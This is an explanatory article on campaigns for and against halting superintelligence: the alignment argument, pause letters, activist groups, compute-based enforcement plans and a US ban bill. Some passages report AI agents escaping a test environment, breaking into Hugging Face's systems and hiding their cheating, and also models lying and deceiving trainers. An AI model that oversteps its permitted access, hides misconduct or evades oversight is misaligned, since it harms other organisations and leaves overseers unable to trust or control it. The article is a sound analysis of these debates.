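# Movements for and against the idea that AI threatens human survival

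## How warnings about superintelligence became a public cause

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival fear that a company or a government will build a superintelligence, lose control of it, and so cause human extinction. A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built one yet. They often speak more broadly of existential risk, which covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. For about two decades the idea occupied a small circle of programmers, philosophers and donors. Since 2023 it has become a public cause, with campaign groups, marches and bills before legislatures, and its opponents have organised as well.

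### The basic argument

Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, although many animals are stronger. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, applies the same reasoning to machines. People used their intelligence to develop tools and strategies for controlling their surroundings, and a superintelligent system could probably develop its own. If its goals conflicted with human goals, humans would be in the weaker position.

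Whether the goals would conflict depends on how developers make these systems. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing goals into it line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on set tasks, and many different inner workings can produce the same good scores. AISafety.info, a website that explains the subject to newcomers, gives the example of developers who train a model to act morally but may end up with one that only pretends to and avoids getting caught breaking the rules. Developers understand too little of a model's inner workings to check which kind they have. Researchers call the task of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend "alignment".

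A system with the wrong goals could be dangerous without being hostile. The MIRI report accepts that a machine would have no inborn lust for power, since it shares no evolutionary history with humans, but argues that more resources help with nearly any goal. A system whose only aim was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and electricity and if nobody could switch it off. Energy and land used this way would no longer be available to people, who need them to live.

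Engineers usually make a new machine safe by watching early versions fail, but AISafety.info holds that humanity may have only one chance with superintelligence, because a system with the wrong goals could work against later attempts to correct it. The rest of the argument concerns competition among companies and governments. Each expects large rewards from building superintelligence first and fears that a less careful rival will do so if it holds back, so someone may build one before anyone knows how to align it.

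Some critics doubt that trained models have lasting goals, rather than habits of response that vary with the prompt. Others expect capability to grow gradually, so that developers can find and repair dangerous tendencies in weaker systems first. An essay in the British magazine Prospect makes the more basic objection that "general intelligence", as the companies use the phrase, is an arbitrary bundle of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful, and that AI's real successes have come from models that do one thing well. That last point now looks weaker. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, while working with Claude, the company's general-purpose chatbot. But a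 system could be that good at mathematics and still have no goals of its own, and much of the disagreement about extinction is about goals.

People who accept the argument disagree about the odds. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI, has said 10% to 20%. These numbers reflect how worried informed people are, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

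### From mailing lists to ChatGPT

Much of the argument took shape on transhumanist mailing lists, where subscribers in the 1990s discussed how technology might lengthen human life and raise human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who posted there, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, but within a few years he concluded that a careless attempt to build it could kill everyone, and the institute began studying how to prevent that. It was renamed MIRI in 2013. Readers of his online essays formed a community and called themselves rationalists because they shared an interest in reasoning well.

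Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much larger readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). Money for the cause came largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority and place great value on even a small cut in the chance of extinction. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became a leading funder of research on AI risk.

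Some of the people who now build AI came out of the same discussions. OpenAI's founders said they started their laboratory in 2015 partly because they worried about unsafe AI. Several of its staff left to form Anthropic in 2021. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has long pitched itself as the more safety-minded company.

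Most of the public had no reason to follow these warnings until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone with a browser could talk to a language model. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a range of worries in the months that followed. Some were about misinformation, bias, plagiarism and copyright. Others, which she thought closer to science fiction, were about systems that develop human-like capabilities and use them to do harm.

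### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on large-scale technological risks since 2014, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for laws, including ones to create a dedicated regulator, track large pools of computing power, and establish liability for harm that AI causes.

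The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter. Its questions range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The organisers did not want to stop all AI research or ban products already on the market, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The news site The Decoder highlighted the researchers among them: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models; and three people from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Nobody from OpenAI had signed at that point. The institute's count later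 reached 31,810, but no pause followed. The first reference in the letter's notes was to a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who responded with a rebuttal of the letter.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. *Statement on AI Risk* declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared it. They proposed no law, deadline or halt. Hinton signed weeks after leaving Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Other signatories included Bengio, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the heads of the three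 leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

OpenAI was absent from the early list of signatories to the March letter but prominent on the May statement. The difference is easy to understand, since a pause would have delayed the company's next model and the statement committed it to nothing. Goudarzi asked at the time why people with such grave fears kept improving the technology. Bender replied to the statement more bluntly that the industry was shouting about a monster to distract from data theft, wasted energy and bias.

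### From a bestseller to a resignation

People who took the danger seriously had disagreed about tone for years. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes one group, the incrementalists, who think that moderate language keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government. MIRI's staff think the public is tired of careful phrasing and might rise against AI if someone put the case plainly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), co-written by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, puts it plainly. It argues that sufficiently capable AIs will develop goals that conflict with people's, and that people would lose the conflict. It also describes one way extinction could happen and what the two writers think survival would require. The book was published on 16 September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller.

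Five weeks later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute launched a demand that went well beyond a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's own pages give later totals of 71,390 and 134,015, presumably from different dates.

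The signatories held a much wider range of political views than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry and Meghan. It lists no head of a leading AI company. Russell, who signed, objected to the word "ban" and called the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures. The same day, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the figure seems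 to include everyone except the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, and a person can oppose the lack of rules without opposing the race.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI later said the agents had downloaded four private code repositories but had not affected OpenAI customers' data. It called the episode a "warning shot" (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced unauthorised access by its own models.

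According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and the agents were looking for the solution to an exercise it had set them. This fits the part of the extinction argument about resources and means, since agents with no hostile purpose broke into another firm's computers because doing so helped with a trivial task. The episode is weaker support for the idea that machines will acquire their own goals, because OpenAI supplied this one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the breach as a reason for more openness and for giving everyone with systems to defend broad access to AI.

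That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which make the most capable general-purpose models, signed a call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, reached a far larger audience on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

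Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would start cutting corners. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so his warning is hard to read as an attempt to raise that company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but wrote in the thread that preventing a global race might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

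Two of his former colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were more concerned.

Sceptics asked why any of this should persuade outsiders. The essay in Prospect observed that none of the claims was new and that journalists had barely examined where they came from. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but sees them as ideologues who talked one another into the same conclusions within the rationalist community. Coxon's posts did contain little new evidence about what AI systems can do, but it was new for current staff of a leading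 company to agree with him under their own names.

A US Senate subcommittee responded within weeks with a hearing on rogue AI agents, and campaign groups reported a surge in sign-ups. The newsletter thezvi, which shares the insiders' fears, reported polling by David Shor in which 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Shor also ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, so this fear was not yet likely to decide their votes. In late November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and urged the industry to change course, while Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act.

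### Four positions

People who want to curb AI development disagree about whether to slow it or to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Miotti argues that slowing the approach to an uncontrollable system does nothing to reduce the threat, and that governments must prohibit such systems worldwide. Amodei asks for a slower pace. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, he named cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption and loss of control as serious risks in an essay he published days after Coxon's resignation. Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 online video creators launched in October 2026, wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

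Accelerationists oppose these warnings and want AI developed as fast as possible. Their online movement is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. President Trump has often sounded close to them. He called claims about AI risk a "hoax" and promised to do nothing to "stifle" the technology, but he also published an accord in September 2026 in which six companies accepted voluntary safety commitments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Critics who prioritize AI's present harms distrust both the warnings and the boosters. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in *Prospect* that rules for "a future fantasy" would leave the technology already in use ungoverned.

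Some people do not fit neatly into any of these positions. Karpf, for example, wants to slow the industry through local fights over data centres but does not expect superintelligence to kill anybody.

| Position | What its holders fear most | What they want | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Extinction, or permanent loss of control to a superintelligence | A pause in training more capable models, or an international ban on building superintelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI; Andrea Miotti of ControlAI; the protest group PauseAI; the Future of Life Institute |
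| Slow down under rules | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, all made worse by a race | A slower pace that companies and governments coordinate, with binding safety rules | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Team Human |
| Build faster | Losing AI's benefits, or the lead over China, to regulation and delay | Rapid development with few legal restraints | The investor Marc Andreessen; Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc; Donald Trump in many of his statements |
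| Put present harms first | Lost jobs, bias, theft of creative work, and the power of AI companies | Enforceable rules for systems already in use, with advice from experts outside the industry | Emily Bender; Timnit Gebru; Jack Stilgoe |

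## The case for stopping: campaigns to pause or ban superintelligence

Campaigners for a halt disagree about how long it should last and how to achieve it, but most rely on the same argument. MIRI's technical governance team, which designs policy, sets it out in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, that a failure could be final, and that competition will keep companies and governments from stopping on their own. It concludes that only an enforced worldwide halt would be enough.

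### The argument for a halt

The claim that nobody can make superintelligence safe rests largely on failures at easier tasks. Developers try to stop their models from giving certain answers, but users can still get those answers with carefully worded prompts called jailbreaks. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues doubt that companies unable to prevent this today will control something far more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave campaigners another example. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. If so, the agents understood what people wanted and did something else, so clearer instructions would not have helped.

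The protest group Stop AI goes further and says the safety problem has no solution, because no experiment could prove that a system smarter than people will never want something that leads to extinction. No experiment could prove that an aircraft will never crash either, but people still fly because a crash does not cause human extinction and engineers can learn from it. Stop AI's argument therefore also depends on the claim that a failure with superintelligence would be final.

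Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. They oppose waiting for a clear sign of danger, since nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police everyone who runs a copy as well as everyone who trains a new one.

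Arguments for a halt rest on different estimates of the risk. MIRI's best-known slogan implies that disaster is nearly certain. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many experts give, and point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The lower figure is easier to defend, but it leaves more to prove about a halt, which at 10% is worth having only if it removes more danger than it creates.

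Because companies and countries compete, campaigners do more than ask companies to be careful. PauseAI says in its *Theory of Change* that it expects no single company or country to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also argued that licensing rules or a single international laboratory would not solve the problem, because regulators and international officials know no better than the companies how to align a superintelligence.

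The rival camps reject different parts of the argument for stopping. Advocates of slower, regulated development accept the danger but think that safety research can keep up with capability, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough. Accelerationists mostly deny that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, accepts that building superintelligence is risky but sees the race as a reason to continue, because letting China build it first would be riskier. Many critics who put present harms first doubt that superintelligence is coming at all.

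### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, founded in 2023, is a volunteer movement that wants to halt the development of frontier models everywhere. In its charter, PauseAI (2026) describes a federation of national chapters and local groups that share a message but run many of their own affairs. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. In the charter, PauseAI asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and says it does not oppose technology or want a permanent stop.

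PauseAI has changed what its proposed pause would cover. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model behind the open letter of 2023. A few months later PauseAI (2025) asked instead for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", presumably because companies had already passed the old threshold. The pause could also be permanent. The 2024 proposal accepts that alignment may prove impossible and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* defines the pause as an international ban on creating a superintelligent AI.

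PauseAI tries to look reasonable and to keep its membership broad. In its statement of values, it welcomes people who worry about cybersecurity or democracy rather than extinction, stays out of party politics, and lets members use AI, as the group does to translate its website. Its code of conduct requires protesters to remain nonviolent and obey the law.

Stop AI differs from PauseAI in seeking a permanent halt and in its willingness to break the law. It wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, and break up companies devoted to building them. Its members accept arrest and have gone on trial for blockading OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares their civil disobedience with that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and notes that AI safety advocates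 had traditionally worked from the inside, with laboratories and think tanks. Stop AI says it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does.

Some of Stop AI's demands have little to do with extinction. The group wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, video and audio, and to let members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work. These demands might appeal to people who mainly fear for their jobs, but they would also take away products that many people use every day. The group would require officials of a new federal AI agency to believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, so nobody in the agency could conclude that the ban was no longer needed.

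Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which mainly lobbies legislators for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he published with three co-writers in 2024, aims to prevent anyone from building it for 20 years while countries create institutions to manage the risk. MIRI's staff once did mainly mathematical research on alignment, but now they write books for the public and draft a treaty they hope governments will sign.

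Stop the AI Race demands that each leading lab promise to pause if the other labs credibly do the same. A company that made the promise would not fall behind, since it would have to stop only when its rivals did. This addresses the usual excuse that a careful company that paused would let a careless one take the lead. The demand does not settle who would judge whether a rival had really stopped, and a promise among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

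The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, proposes a treaty with a different kind of condition: countries would pause AI once their official safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Governments might find that easier to sign, because development could continue until then. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, and MIRI's team thinks nobody can count on that.

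| Group | Pause or ban | Who must act | Condition for lifting | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause, which could become permanent | All UN member states, by treaty; single countries can start now | Binding international standards, guaranteed safety and democratic control | Nonviolent protest within the law |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban | Governments, starting with the United States | None | Civil disobedience, including barricades, without violence |
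| ControlAI | Ban | Governments worldwide | Its 2024 plan aims for 20 years without superintelligence | Lobbying legislators |
| MIRI | Halt that could last decades | The United States and China first, then all other countries | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, and controls on misuse | Books, treaty drafts and a march |
| Stop the AI Race | Pause by each lab if the others do the same | The leading AI companies | No general test; each promise depends on the other labs also stopping | Public pressure on the companies |

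### How governments would enforce a halt

Most enforcement plans focus on computer chips, because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a frontier model and few companies can make them. Inspectors can also count chips far more easily than they can monitor researchers' ideas. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform.

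Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and their proposed agreement makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. PauseAI's 2024 proposal set its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

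Stop AI would also begin with a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but would then cut it to 10¹² for anything that uses a neural network, the type of program behind nearly all modern AI. A recent phone can perform 10¹² operations in about a second. The group compares the figure with the speed of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and seems to have confused a machine's speed with the total number of operations it performs. The lower limit would forbid almost every neural network now in use. The group accepts that this could cause infrastructure to collapse, which it considers better than extinction.

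To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Under MIRI's plan, intelligence agencies and police forces would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and surprise inspections, while officials tracked new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would make it hard to hide a large training run but not a small one. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week for one of 10²².

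Inside the monitored buildings, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need physical access at first, but engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would reduce the number of visits.

Governments could also control the machines that make the chips. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends tracking extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine costs about $400 million, so its sale is much easier to trace than the sale of a $40,000 chip. A country trying to build its own would first have to master cutting-edge lasers and optics. The post acknowledges that tracking the machines would do nothing about chips already sold.

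An international agreement would coordinate these measures. MIRI's version begins with an executive council of the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and enough influence to bring in other countries. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and, if they tried to build a superintelligence, sanctions. If sanctions failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare these means, which they do not list, with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so enforcing a halt could lead to armed conflict.

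Under *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the book's website, an international agency could demand saved copies of a model during training and order the developer to pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The agency would keep what it learned secret unless it found a violation. PauseAI proposes a similar agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its role would be broader in one respect, because it would have to approve both training runs for models above a certain size and the release of models to the public.

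Negotiations on this scale take a long time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals after nine years of intermittent talks. That is too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, so MIRI's team suggests starting with transparency between governments and adding the strict limits later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-writers include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, calls for a "Compute Pause Button", a system that governments could use to cut off the computing power for dangerous training.

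### Cheating, secret projects and better algorithms

Aaron Scher of MIRI and his colleagues assume that the United States and China could not trust each other to obey. They reject any scheme in which countries merely report what they own, because each side would suspect the other of hiding chips. A harder problem is that the same chips and skills serve both harmless and dangerous work. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart.

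A government might also run a secret project. A data centre large enough for frontier training would be hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity and employs many people who might talk. MIRI's team thinks large secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but warns that this may change as governments recognise the geopolitical importance of superintelligence. Even after an agreement, leaders who suspected a hidden project might abandon the halt and race to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well their safeguards would prevent this.

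They also chose to leave existing chips in use, so a country that openly quit the agreement could resume training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips because they thought destroying them would get less political support, and because people could keep benefiting from current AI.

Better algorithms threaten the whole approach. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little more than four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that needs 10²⁶ today, and the limit would be largely ineffective. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years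 of ordinary progress. Eventually someone might be able to train a dangerous system on home computers, which governments could not monitor without spying on everyone.

Campaigners therefore propose restricting research as well. Scher and colleagues want to ban work that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement impossible to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. PauseAI would consider banning the publication of more efficient training methods, and would enforce the ban much as governments already suppress illegal pornography. It would also consider slowing improvements in chips.

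This is the most troubling part of the plan for anyone who values open science, as its designers admit. It may also have become harder to carry out since they wrote it. Their estimate of how many people governments would need to watch assumes that humans do the research. By September 2026, the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were warning that AI models could automate research to build smarter AI. If that happened, a monitored laboratory might need few human experts. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would work if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that delay could make it ineffective. They had already noticed that some new models performed better when they used more computation to answer questions, which a limit on training does not cover.

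A halt could also make AI development more dangerous when it resumes. *Pause For Thought*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses "compute overhang", in which chips keep improving while companies cannot train larger models, so the first models after the pause could be much stronger than the last ones before it. *AI pause will likely backfire* contends that sudden jumps in capability account for almost all the risk of catastrophe from systems with the wrong goals, because they leave researchers less time to study each system, work out how to improve it and intervene. Both arguments are strong objections to a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023. They are weaker against a halt that lasts until researchers have solved alignment, though MIRI's plan would still leave some overhang because it allows factories to keep making chips.

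Critics also fear the powers governments would need to enforce a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that badly designed ones could benefit authoritarian states. MIRI's team concedes that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but replies that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is far off, governments would gain these powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent.

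The political obstacle is at least as large as the technical ones. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that the United States would have to give up its lead. Their plan would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors. The plan depends on leaders changing their minds once they understand the risk.

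### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. They had announced the bill on 3 September.

The definition of superintelligence became narrower between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary for the announcement, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower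 humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Under the earlier wording, the permanent ban would have applied to a system that only equalled people, as the strongest models of 2026 arguably do on a broad range of tasks.

A ban has to work before anyone builds a system that could destroy humanity, but officials would find it hard to test for that ability in advance. The bill therefore also prohibits systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. Officials could test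 for these signs more easily, but the one on deception might cover too much. If current models already lie to their users, as MIRI's team says, a strict reading would forbid products that millions of people use.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would enforce the law. Work on advanced AI would stop immediately and could resume only after the department was running and had issued safety rules. The pause has no fixed length, so its effect would depend largely on how quickly an administration set up the department and how strict it made the rules. Once work resumed, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

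People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this would let a court force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

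Sanders's office justified the bill partly by citing the summer's security incidents. It pointed to the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and to a Meta model that hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. The office also quoted AI companies' earlier statements that they would halt development if it became unsafe, and complained that no company had done anything meaningful to back them up.

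Several employees of those companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current course. Some safety advocates were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

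The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, but the domestic pause would begin regardless of what other countries did. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to this. If China is still six months behind, as MIRI estimated, their objection has merit, and a long American pause would need a deal with China soon after it began. Sanders believes such a deal is possible because Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. President Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in".

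The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee after its introduction and has not moved since. On 2 December, two days after Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. Only the president can formally do that, and no vote followed (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders told critics who consider him an alarmist that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. He is then due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which will let him hold hearings on AI. To become law, the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

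## The case for slowing down under rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI could cause a catastrophe but opposes both a pause and a ban. He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. People who take this position want careful companies to keep building while the law makes every leading company test its models, disclose the risks and, if necessary, keep to a common limit on the pace of development.

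### Why careful companies should keep building

Many organisations can build powerful AI, and Amodei thinks the danger depends heavily on how they do it, so he does not regard the risk as a fixed probability. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how thoroughly the developer tests them. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

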